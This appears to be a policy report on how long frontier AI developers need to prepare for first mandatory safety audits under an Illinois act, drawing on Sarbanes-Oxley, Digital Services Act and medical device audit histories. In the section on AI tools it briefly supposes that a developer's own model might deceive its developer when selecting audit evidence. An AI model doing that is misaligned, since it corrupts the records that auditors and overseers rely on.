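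Until the law changes, a developer can reduce the problem through its own contract. The board's audit committee, rather than the chief executive, could choose the auditor and appoint her for three years at a fixed fee, with dismissal only for stated reasons such as a leak of secrets. She would then have less to fear from writing a harsh first report. The company could also publish the contract's main terms and promise to explain any early dismissal. The company would still have chosen her, however, and near the end of the third year she may begin to think about renewal. The committee could rule out a second term from the start, but the company would then lose an auditor who had learned how it works.

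## How long first audit cycles took in other fields

No frontier developer has yet gone through a mandatory audit, so evidence on how long preparation takes must come from other fields. Three regimes are useful because companies under each one faced a different obstacle. US listed companies had to build and document internal controls under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Large online platforms faced auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) before anyone had settled what many of its terms meant. Makers of medical devices had to wait for assessors under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

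A developer needs to know its lead time, from the decision to build the structure to the day an auditor can test it. Public records rarely show when a company began work, but they do show when lawmakers passed a law, when regulators issued the rules and when the first reports appeared. The intervals between these dates are a rough substitute for lead time.

### Internal controls: Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

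The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, wrote the rules for Section 404 of the act. A company's annual report must include a report by management on its internal control over financial reporting and a report by its accounting firm on the same controls, as the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) explains.

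Accounting firms already audited these companies' accounts every year, and a 1992 framework from COSO, a group of professional bodies, provided criteria for internal control. A 1977 law also required listed companies to keep adequate accounting controls. But many had never documented and tested their controls in a way an outsider could check.

The SEC adopted its rule in June 2003 and told larger companies to start with fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2004. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure*, a release from February 2004, postponed the start for larger companies, broadly those with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors, to the first fiscal year ending on or after 15 November 2004 (Journal of Accountancy, 2005). The PCAOB adopted its standard for the auditors in March 2004, and the SEC approved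 it on 17 June, five months before the earliest year-end covered. Companies with calendar fiscal years published their first reports in about March 2005, 31 months after the law.

The work cost far more than the SEC had expected. In 2003 it estimated an average of about $91,000 a year for each company, not counting the auditor's fee. In a later survey by the consultancy CRA International for the four largest accounting firms, companies with a market value above $700 million reported an average first-year cost of about $8.5 million, including the auditor's fee, and smaller ones about $1.2 million. The SEC's average covered many very small companies, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but company size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the second year, costs fell by about 44 per cent at the larger companies and 31 per cent at the smaller ones, which suggests that much of the first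 year's spending was on setup.

The research firm Audit Analytics found that auditors reported a material weakness at about 16 per cent of companies in the first year and about 10 per cent in the second. The first figure probably understates how many companies began with serious flaws, because the auditor's opinion covers only the year-end. A company that found a weakness in May and fixed it by November could still pass. A frontier developer whose audit covers a whole year could not pass this way, because a model it released in March without a risk assessment would remain a deviation.

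The SEC repeatedly postponed Section 404 for smaller companies. Each report became compulsory for fiscal years ending on or after the date shown in the table.

| SEC decision | Management's report | Auditor's report |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 15 April 2005 | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 | 15 July 2007 |
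| December 2006 | 15 December 2007 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | Unchanged | 15 December 2009 |
| October 2009 | Unchanged | 15 June 2010 |

The auditor's report never became compulsory for these companies, because Congress permanently exempted them in July 2010.

Only some of the delays reflected the work of building controls, so the eight years don't show how long small companies needed. In March 2005, the SEC official Alan Beller cited "the burdens in designing and implementing" compliance, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Delays Certain SOX Compliance Deadlines 12 Months*. The last two delays had other causes. In 2008 the SEC wanted time to study whether new rules had made the audits more cost-effective, as Cooley's *Final rules posted for SOX 404(b) extension* reported, and in 2009 it was still waiting for the results, as the lawyer Cydney Posner explained in *SEC extends SOX 404(b)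 compliance date*. The date for management's own report is better evidence of how long companies needed to prepare, and even that came more than five years after the law.

The SEC also let newly public companies omit both reports from their first annual report, according to Cooley's *SEC extends SOX 404 compliance dates*. Illinois gives a newly qualifying developer only 90 days before its audit duty begins.

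The first audit standard lasted only until 2007, when the PCAOB replaced it with a shorter one, later renumbered AS 2201. Auditors were now to concentrate on the greatest risks and no longer had to give a separate opinion on how management had reached its own assessment. SEC staff found in 2009 that the average cost for companies subject to both reports had fallen from $2.87 million before the 2007 changes to $2.33 million afterwards. A frontier developer should likewise expect the first accepted audit method to change within a few years and avoid building its records around one auditor's checklist.

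### Unclear criteria: the Digital Services Act

The DSA dates from 19 October 2022, and Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The European Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023, and the first audit period began on 25 August, according to Holistic AI's *The conclusion of the first independent DSA audit period*.

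The European Commission's rules for the auditors came later. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) is dated 20 October 2023 and entered into force on 22 February 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Delegated regulation laying down rules on the performance of audits*). By then, half of the first audit period had passed.

Unclear criteria made the conclusions of the first reports less useful, but the reports were still on time. Auditors signed many of them in the last days of August 2024, and the platforms had to publish them by 28 November, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

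In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 reports. She names ten services audited by the accounting firm EY, although she gives its total as nine. Deloitte audited four and KPMG three, while X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. Zornetta doubts whether the accounting firms had the expertise to judge content moderation, and she found that most audits relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents.

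For each obligation, the auditor had to reach a positive, "positive with comments" or negative conclusion, and one negative conclusion made the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years. KPMG was one of the auditors, and it chose the category for some conclusions that other firms had worded differently.

| Result | First cycle (2024) | Second cycle (2025) |
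|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |

The last row makes the platforms look worse than the other rows do, because a service could receive a negative opinion even if it met nearly all its obligations. An earlier KPMG article counted 18 negative reports in the first cycle because it used "negative" more broadly.

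### How the auditors handled undefined terms

The DSA contains many expressions such as "without undue delay" and "frequently". When the Commission consulted on the audit rules in 2023, major audit firms objected to having to define the criteria themselves. They warned that the reports would be hard to compare and that defining the criteria could compromise their independence. The Commission kept its approach because it wanted auditors to have the flexibility to develop good practices.

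In most cases, the platforms supplied the definitions. Holznagel read most of the reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and used EY's audit of Facebook as his main example. EY's contract barred it from interpreting the law. It copied the legal text into its report as the criterion and added Meta's definition where one existed. Meta had decided, for instance, that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven infringements in a year. Holznagel considers this generous to offenders, and he found no passage in which EY called any of Meta's definitions inadequate.

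Some definitions were too vague to test, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). Auditors also treated the same problem differently. One article concerned out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, but the Commission had not yet published an official list of them. Zalando's auditor declined to give an opinion on the article, while others left it out of their audits or reached a positive conclusion because the platform had done what it could. A reader comparing only the results might have thought Zalando was less compliant.

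EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its Facebook audit because the Commission was investigating the platform and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel argues that the law doesn't allow auditors to skip these provisions, which are probably the ones readers care about most. FTI faced the same situation at X but went ahead with its assessment, and wrote that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments. An Illinois auditor could face the same problem if the Attorney General were investigating an incident at the developer.

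The other gap concerned algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the service's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording elsewhere. If an accounting firm included the same disclaimer in a frontier AI audit, its conclusions about governance might still be sound, but readers would learn little about whether the company's safeguards worked.

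Unclear criteria were a problem, but KPMG attributed the negative conclusions mainly to missing controls, incomplete records, staff who had not followed procedures, and processes that were still too new. In about four-fifths of cases, auditors tested individual outcomes instead of relying only on the platform's controls. KPMG linked this to the short preparation time.

Missing records limited what Deloitte could check in two of its audits. LinkedIn had no documented list of the processes and systems behind its transparency report, and the auditors could not find another way to check the figures. Booking.com had kept too little documentation for the auditors to rely on its controls. According to Zornetta, the auditors reached no conclusion on 30 of the 80 requirements that applied to the company.

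### What changed in the second cycle

The share of negative conclusions almost halved, but compliance may not have improved by the same amount, because four services were new and some of the others had changed auditor. X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). In the first cycle, X was the only service with a negative conclusion on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the second, it had no negative conclusion on any obligation, although its overall opinion was still negative because of the Commission's investigations. It is unclear from the totals whether X repaired its processes or BDO applied a different standard.

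Some faults persisted into the second cycle. In that cycle, 43 per cent of the reports contained a negative conclusion on the provision that requires platforms to notify people promptly of decisions on content they have reported and to explain how they can challenge them. KPMG also found that auditors still often had to test individual outcomes because platforms lacked controls over their compliance departments.

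Meanwhile, the criteria kept changing. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors on 14 July 2025, when the first platforms had almost completed their second audit period. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in Compact, KPMG authors expect these guidelines, new rules on data access for researchers and a code on disinformation to broaden the third audit. Companies therefore had to build their controls for the first two audits before the criteria were final.

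### Too few assessors: the Medical Device Regulation

In the EU, the maker of a pacemaker or hip implant needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. On 5 April 2017, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which set stricter rules for devices and notified bodies. Each body needed a new designation, even if it had assessed devices for decades.

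Notified bodies could apply for designation from 26 November 2017. The British organisation BSI was the first to receive it, in January 2019, 14 months later and 16 months before the regulation was due to apply. In April 2020 the EU postponed the start by a year, to 26 May 2021, because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Most devices with a certificate under the old rules could stay on the market until May 2024, but new certificates came slowly. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadline. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then.

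Regulation (EU) 2023/607, adopted in March 2023, gave manufacturers until 31 December 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and until 31 December 2028 for the others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by 26 September 2024. The extension gave years to companies already in the queue but only a few months to those that had not yet booked an assessor.

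The shortage of assessors was only part of the cause. There were far fewer applications than expiring certificates, so many manufacturers had apparently not applied. However, one application may replace several certificates, and companies may have planned to withdraw some products. The Commission also blamed manufacturers' lack of preparation. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company that expects a delay at the assessor has less reason to hurry its own work.

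### The intervals compared

The table gives the intervals in rounded months. For Sarbanes-Oxley, it follows a larger company whose fiscal year is the calendar year.

| Regime | Law to standard | Standard to first audit period | First period to published report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404 | 23 months, to the SEC's approval of the audit standard | 6 months, to the audited date of 31 December 2004 | 2 to 3 months | 31 months |
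| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | 16 months, to the entry into force of the audit rules | None: the period began 6 months before the rules applied | 15 months from the start of the period | 25 months |
| Medical Device Regulation | No separate audit standard; 21 months to the first designated assessor | 28 months from that designation to the start of the regulation | No published audit report; 7 years and 7 months from the start to the last deadline | 11 years and 9 months to the last deadline |

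The third interval is short for Sarbanes-Oxley because the auditor's opinion covers a single date. If it were counted from the start of the fiscal year, it would be about 14 months, almost the same as under the DSA. When an audit covers a full year, the first public report is therefore likely to come more than a year after that year begins.

The medical device figures measure how long it takes to move thousands of existing products to a new system, so they are weak evidence of how long one well-prepared manufacturer needed. The time BSI needed to become designated is more relevant to AI, because California plans to designate its own assessors.

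The Illinois Act's audit duty begins just under 18 months after the Act was signed, and nobody had set a binding audit standard by December 2026. If the first audit covers all of 2028 and the report appears in the first half of 2029, the time from signing to report will be 30 to 36 months, similar to Sarbanes-Oxley or somewhat longer. A snapshot audit with a report in the first half of 2028 would shorten that to 18 to 24 months, less than in any of the three regimes.

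### What carries over to frontier developers

A long queue for audits is unlikely because there are few frontier developers. Six companies signed the White House Accord, whereas medical device makers had more than 20,000 certificates to replace. But qualified auditors are so scarce that even six developers could compete for the same people. The greater risk is that a legislature requires developers to use a licensed auditor before the state has licensed any. If California took as long to process an application as the EU took to process BSI's, an assessor that applied in May 2027 would be designated in July 2028.

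The developers are also rich, so the postponements for small US companies are a poor guide to how long the developers need. A first-year cost of $8.5 million would be less than 2 per cent of revenue even for a developer just above the Illinois threshold. But wealth did not guarantee good results in the first DSA audits. The first cycle covered services owned by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, including Microsoft's LinkedIn, whose auditors could not verify its figures. Alphabet and Meta may now have an advantage because they have staff who have been through several DSA audits and could advise their AI divisions.

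Frontier developers change faster than most companies that Section 404 covers. A business that pays its suppliers the same way every year can reuse its controls and documents, which is probably one reason costs fell so sharply in the second year. A developer that revises its safety policy as often as Anthropic does may have to redesign some controls each year and save less. Platforms had a milder form of this problem. KPMG noted that several introduced improvements only midway through the second audit period, so their auditors had to examine both the old and new processes in one year.

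Brundage and colleagues propose to deal with rapid change by dividing the work. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance in depth, and do further reviews after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes daily. This would also help a developer prepare, because it can build the board's oversight and the release rule early and expect them to last, while leaving the details of particular tests until later.

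The Illinois audit most resembles the DSA audit in its standards, but DSA auditors at least had a required level of assurance and a fixed set of conclusions, and most also followed ISAE 3000. The first Illinois reports could therefore be even harder to compare than the DSA reports.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a body like the PCAOB to write standards and supervise auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in July 2002, in the same law that contains Section 404, but the board did not adopt its standard for Section 404 until March 2004. If a similar body for AI were created in early 2027 and also took 20 months, its standard would arrive in autumn 2028. The first Illinois audits will probably have to rely on methods that auditors and developers agree on between themselves.

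### Why hard cases are easier to find

These three regimes all had well-known difficulties, which made them more likely to be written about. Postponements produce official notices, high costs prompt surveys, and negative reports attract scholars, but hardly anyone writes about a first audit that starts on time and finds little. A sample drawn from the literature will therefore tend to overstate how long first cycles take and how badly they go.

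A wider comparison does not solve the problem. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes, including those for civil aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants and company accounts. They chose critical sectors with rapid innovation, which makes the cases more relevant to AI but less typical of audits in general. They were studying who should do the auditing, and did not measure how effective the regimes were or how long companies took to prepare. A better sample would start with every law that introduced a compulsory audit in a given period, whether or not anything went wrong.

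Most of the intervals in the table end on a deadline, so they partly measure how much time lawmakers allowed. The DSA platforms published in November 2024 because they had to. Some might have been ready a year earlier, while Booking.com and LinkedIn clearly needed longer than they had.

Some first audits under these regimes went well. About five in six of the larger US companies had no material weakness in the first year of Section 404. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in its first DSA audit, and the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion in its first audit a year later. The reports do not describe how these organisations prepared. An organisation that does well in its first audit can also do badly in the next. In its second year, Wikipedia had a higher share of negative conclusions than any other service.

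## Why preparation takes long: the argument and its objections

The case for starting long before the first audit rests on five premises:

1. An audit of conduct over a period needs controls that already run when the period opens.
2. The steps depend on one another. A company has to settle its wording before it can design controls, run the controls before it has records of them, and have records before it can hold a dry run, a rehearsal of the audit.
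3. Some steps wait on outsiders, such as recruits, board members, auditors and the bodies that write standards.
4. First attempts partly fail, so the company needs time for repairs.
5. Models and rules change while the work is going on.

If all five hold, a company cannot make up for a late start by spending more. But some are stronger than others, and several objections, if correct, mean that preparation could take considerably less time.

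### Whether controls must run from the first day

An auditor who reports on a whole year needs evidence from the whole year, but that evidence does not always have to come from a control. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act mostly tested individual outcomes. An Illinois auditor could likewise check each of the invented company's 40 releases against the deployment log and the test output. She might conclude that all of them followed the framework, even if the company had no release control until June. She would need the log to do this, and she would still have to criticise the missing control when she assessed internal controls.

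The company could also agree with its auditor on a later period, such as July to December 2028. That would postpone the test by six months, but not the duty to comply with the framework. The premise is therefore strong for records and compliance, and somewhat weaker for the controls.

### The longest chain of steps

The lead time depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, not on the total amount of work. The table shows this for the invented company, which starts with a vague framework and no internal audit team. All the durations are assumptions.

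| Step | Has to wait for | Months | Done by month | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the wording | Nothing | 2 | 2 | Hardly, because the same few people must agree |
| Build the controls | Wording | 3 | 5 | Yes, with more engineers |
| Run the controls | Controls | 3 | 8 | No |
| Hold the dry run | Records and a head of internal audit | 2 | 10 | Partly |
| Repair what it finds | Dry run | 2 | 12 | Partly |
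| Run and recheck the repaired controls | Repairs | 1 | 13 | No |
| Recruit a head of internal audit | Nothing | 5 | 5 | Partly |
| Choose an auditor and agree on access | Wording | 4 | 6 | Partly |
| Set up a board committee and hold two quarterly meetings | Nothing | 6 | 6 | Hardly |

The steps take 28 months in total, but the company is ready after 13 because the last three run alongside the others. If extra engineers built the controls in two months, the company would be ready a month earlier. If a better recruitment firm found the head of internal audit in three months, the company would be ready no sooner, because the dry run can't start before the end of month 8. But if the search took a year, the dry run would start four months late and preparation would take 17 months, unless the company paid an outside firm to lead the dry run.

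Time spent running the controls is different, because faults appear only when an event such as a release tests them. Suppose 3 of a year's 40 releases break the rule, at random. In three months the company makes about ten releases, and there is a 41 per cent chance that none of them breaks the rule. Over six months and 20 releases, that chance falls to 12 per cent. Drills can expose some faults sooner, but the company won't design one for a customer preview if nobody there thinks of it as a release.

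Even if the company could build the controls, hold the dry run and make the repairs instantly, the remaining steps would still take six months.

The order of the steps is less strict than the premise suggests. Engineers can start a deployment log before anyone has defined "release". By September 2024, OpenAI had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to begin carrying out an integrated safety framework that it was still building. Staff also learn which wording works by using it, so a company can overlap the steps if it accepts redoing some of them.

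### How long developers took to keep earlier promises

Developers' own record gives some real intervals, although none of them ends with a control that an outsider has tested.

| Promise or first step | Later result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Companies promise safety frameworks at Seoul, May 2024 | Eleven companies have one, including one draft, March 2025 | 10 months |
| OpenAI forms a safety committee, 28 May 2024 | OpenAI announces that the committee will become independent, 16 September 2024 | 111 days |
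| Anthropic plans a body to elect directors, 2021 | Its appointees hold most board seats, 14 April 2026 | About 5 years |
| OpenAI pledges to admit embedded evaluators, September 2026 | OpenAI announces a pilot with four organisations, 16 November 2026 | About 2 months |

The sixteen companies that made the Seoul promise had about nine months to publish a framework, since the deadline was the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) recorded that only four companies had a framework by September 2024, and three of those had published theirs by the month of the Seoul summit. A month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven frameworks and named seven companies that had promised one but not published it. One of the seven, NVIDIA, had published its framework by December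 2025, when METR counted twelve. By then four more companies had joined the commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as not having kept their promise.

A company can write a framework without recruiting anyone or waiting for an auditor, so nine months should have been ample. The companies that missed the deadline may have lacked interest more than time, since nobody could penalise them. The Seoul record is therefore weak evidence that the work takes long, but it shows that companies often leave such work until a deadline is close.

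OpenAI's committee is better evidence that first attempts need correction. OpenAI could form it in a day because its members were already directors or employees (OpenAI, 2024). One of them was the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions an independent committee would have to question. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was no longer a member, and the committee would have authority to delay a release.

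The repairs continued for at least another year. OpenAI has both a nonprofit board and a company board. In October 2025, after Delaware's attorney general had reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) stated that within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the nonprofit board and the committee, which may have helped to meet this condition.

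Anthropic took much longer, but mostly by choice. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and used the time before the first election, planned for 2023, to improve the legal structure. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control*, dates the majority to April 2026, when the board had seven members. Because Anthropic phased in the trust's power to allow for corrections to an experimental structure, the five years from 2021 to 2026 do not show how long the work required.

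The search for the first five trustees is more informative because it took Anthropic's board a year. Christiano, one of those trustees, later joined OpenAI's safety committee, which suggests that few people have the expertise and independence for such posts, although one case cannot prove it.

Agreements with existing organisations can be much faster. Within about two months of Altman's pledge, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presented protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the US broadcaster NPR reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. If Apollo Research's four-month assignment began with the announcement, it will end in March 2027, about six months after the pledge.

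These cases support the premise about outsiders for senior independent posts, which a company should allow up to a year to fill. They support it much less for contracts with evaluators the company already knows. They also support the premise about repairs, but this evidence is somewhat biased, because a company whose committee works well from the start has no reason to announce a new one.

### Changing models and rules

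Changes during preparation add work, but they are a poor reason to start early. At the usual pace, a company will release about three major models during a year of preparation, and the way it develops them may change too. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, or by about March 2028. His own forecast ranged from several months to several years. If OpenAI is right, the company may have to redesign a control in which a research lead requests access and drafts a risk assessment, just as the first audit period begins.

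The law may also change. The Illinois General Assembly requires the state agency to report by 1 January 2029 and recommend any updates to the Act. That report may come before the first full-year audit is complete.

All this could favour waiting, because controls built later will fit a company's models better. An early start makes sense for things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and how the company keeps its logs, but a later start may be better for the details of a particular biology test.

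### Existing frameworks and a modest audit

Most of the companies that Illinois will audit already publish a framework. Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois law as largely tracking those of California and New York, and California's has applied since January 2026. By January 2028, an established developer will have spent two years under a law that could penalize it for breaching its framework. It ought to have working controls by now. Having them would remove the first two steps of the invented company's plan and leave eight months, as long as an outside firm led the dry run.

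The frameworks themselves give reason to doubt that developers are so far ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria and gave them low scores. It found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. Developers may also fail to do what their frameworks say. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on securing model weights, which the Illinois framework must also cover.

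A developer can quickly check how far along it is by picking ten of its commitments and asking an employee outside the safety team to find the records from the last time each one applied. If she finds nine within a day, the company can probably go straight to a dry run of the audit. If she has to ask what three of the commitments mean, the company still has to settle their wording.

The audit is also limited in scope. The auditor does not have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out. The Act grants access to "materials" and does not mention models, so a company could even postpone building a secure environment for outsiders to test its models. That would save a good deal of engineering, but it would not shorten the longest chain of tasks, because the auditor still needs records covering a period of time and has to assess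 the controls in detail.

### The dispute over 18 months

Governor Pritzker signed the Act just under 18 months before the audit requirement begins. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this enough time for developers, regulators and auditors to prepare, and expects the law to speed up the growth of auditing expertise and standards.

Two technology trade associations objected to the audit requirement before the bill was signed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for such audits. It wanted Illinois to first study whether qualified auditors exist and what standards they would apply, as Virginia is doing. Writing for NetChoice, Bos called the timeline unrealistic in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence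 Safety Measures Act* (2026), and argued that more time would not be enough because the bill offered no route to a defined audit method.

Some of Bos's objections no longer apply. She criticised a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, and neither appears in the Act as signed. But she and CCIA were right about the missing standards.

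Neither side estimated how long the preparation takes. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois House Passes SB 315, 110-0* (2026) says CCIA considers the timeline tight "even at 18 months", but CCIA's letter contains no such estimate.

CCIA's claim is a stronger argument against the law's date than against a company's early start. A company can define "release" and keep a deployment log before any auditor is available. If auditors later interpret the Act differently, the company will need fuller records so that more than one auditor can reach a conclusion. The auditors also have more than 18 months, because they could examine conduct in 2028 and report in 2029. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that developers were broadly expected to be able to use the four largest accounting firms.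 It is less certain that those firms will accept the work.

Waiting for a study could also prolong the shortage, because firms have little reason to develop a service that nobody has to buy. The first reports under the Digital Services Act came out on time, even though the rules for auditors arrived late.

On the durations assumed above, 18 months is enough time to prepare. A company that started when Pritzker signed the Act would finish nearly five months early. A company that starts in mid-December 2026 would have only about twelve and a half months, and would still be rechecking its repairs when the duty begins. More engineers could save it a few weeks, but it would not have time for a year-long search for a head of internal audit.

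### What AI tools can shorten

Frontier developers have better AI tools than almost anyone else and could use them to prepare. A model could compare all 6,000 grants of access to model weights with the approvals, whereas a human auditor might sample 29. It could also draft descriptions of the controls and search a framework for undefined terms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive to share directly.

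Such tools could plausibly halve the time the dry run takes and speed up building controls, but they can't recover an objection that nobody wrote down or make the next ten releases happen sooner. Staff also have to check the output, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident did when their AI agents made mistakes. An auditor may refuse to rely on evidence that a developer's own model has selected, particularly if the audit concerns whether that model deceives its developer. The company should therefore keep the original logs and let the auditor repeat the search with another tool.

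### Whether early structures fix bad practice in place

Formal controls can also come too early. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop. He therefore recommends that companies release rough early versions of their safety commitments, try them out and improve them, as technology companies do with their products. He advises critics to worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have left open.

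An audit could discourage a company from improving its procedures. Once the company has trained staff in a procedure and publicly committed to it, replacing it means new training, a published justification and a break in the records. Managers may keep a test they know is weak because it has a clean history. If they replace it with a better one in October, the auditor will have only three months of evidence for the new test.

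However, Karnofsky's method needs time for several attempts, so it favours starting early with rough versions. A company that tries its first release rule in January 2027 can revise it twice before the Illinois framework duty begins. If it waits until autumn for a better design, it will have to try the rule out after the duty has begun, when mistakes in applying it could become breaches. The Act also provides for revision by requiring developers to review their frameworks every year.

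Anthropic designed its trust with a similar problem in mind. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. A developer could likewise make its controls harder to change over time. During 2027, the head of risk could change them after giving written reasons. From January 2028, changes would also need approval from the board's risk committee. Staff would have a year to find the worst mistakes before the stricter rule applied.

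### Established and newly covered developers

For an established developer, the strongest premises are that it needs records from the first day and time to make repairs. The steps also depend on one another, but the company can shorten the sequence if its framework is already clear and its logs go back far enough. Waiting for outsiders mainly affects the board and internal audit, since developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI already work with evaluators. An established developer that starts in December 2026 is starting late but could still be ready in time.

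A developer that Illinois newly covers is in a harder position if it waits until it qualifies. The 90 days apply only to the audit, not to the framework. The steps that money can't shorten take six months in the invented plan, so they wouldn't fit into 90 days even if everything else were instant. The company may be small enough for its founders to settle the wording in a week. But it will probably have fewer people to divide between building a model, approving it and checking the approval, so it may depend more on recruits.

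A developer will usually have more than 90 days' warning. A frontier developer whose revenue for the year passes $500 million at the start of September has four months before the framework duty begins and seven before the audit duty does. A company that already has the revenue can start the work when it plans its first frontier training run. Either company could also agree with its auditor to start the first audit period a few months after it qualifies. The auditor would then have working controls to test, but the company would still be liable for any breach of its framework before that period began.

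## A schedule for the work before the first audit

The invented developer is already covered by the Illinois Act and starts preparing on Monday, 4 January 2027. Its framework is vague and it has no internal audit team. On the durations assumed in the previous section, it needs 14 months, one to find out what is missing and 13 to prepare. If it did every step in order, it would finish at the end of February 2028, two months after the framework duty begins, so some of the steps have to overlap.

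### Preparation times for other kinds of assurance

Two kinds of voluntary assurance offer a rough check on these durations. SOC 2 reports cover a company's controls over customer data, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation.

Secure Controls Framework's *How long does a SOC 2 audit take?* estimates 9 to 15 months from the start of the project to a first Type 2 report, which covers a period of time. A readiness assessment, a form of dry run, adds one to three months. TrustNet, a security assessor, estimates 6 to 12 months for most SOC 2 audits, but its figure includes Type 1 reports, which cover a single date and are quicker.

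The period has no fixed length. *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2* (DeKock, 2024) gives a usual range of 3 to 12 months. Many of DeKock's first-time clients choose three, and he expects them to move to 12 afterwards. According to the accounting firm Schneider Downs, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) suggests at least six months, although an auditor may agree to less the first time. Linford & Company's *What Period Is Covered In A Type II SOC Examination?* quotes the AICPA's reason for suggesting six months in the related SOC 1 reports. A customer's auditor relies on the report, so it should typically overlap with at least six months of the customer's audit period. Nobody relies on an Illinois audit in that way, so six months is a useful convention but doesn't prove how much evidence is enough.

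For ISO/IEC 42001, the phase-by-phase estimates from the compliance company Hicomply (2025) add up to 5 to 11 months, plus time to fix problems. ISMS.online estimates about 5 to 9 months, assuming that some phases overlap. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Process* cites guidance from the certification body BSI that most organisations take 3 to 12 months, and adds that those already certified for information security are usually much faster.

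All these estimates come from organisations with an interest in the work, and most of them sell it, so they have a reason to make it look manageable. The estimates are also for audits with settled criteria and plenty of assessors. A frontier developer should probably treat them as minimums.

Internal audit may take longer. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) gives newly listed companies one year to set up the function, under a rule change the SEC approved in its *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Amending 303A.00*. In July 2026 the exchange proposed extending this to five years because companies had found one year difficult (Dunshee, *IPOs*, 2026). Most of the more than 100 comment letters opposed the plan or expressed concerns, according to CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline*. An accounting professor objected that the exchange had not identified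 how many companies were affected. One supporter of the proposal called one year fast but thought five might be excessive.

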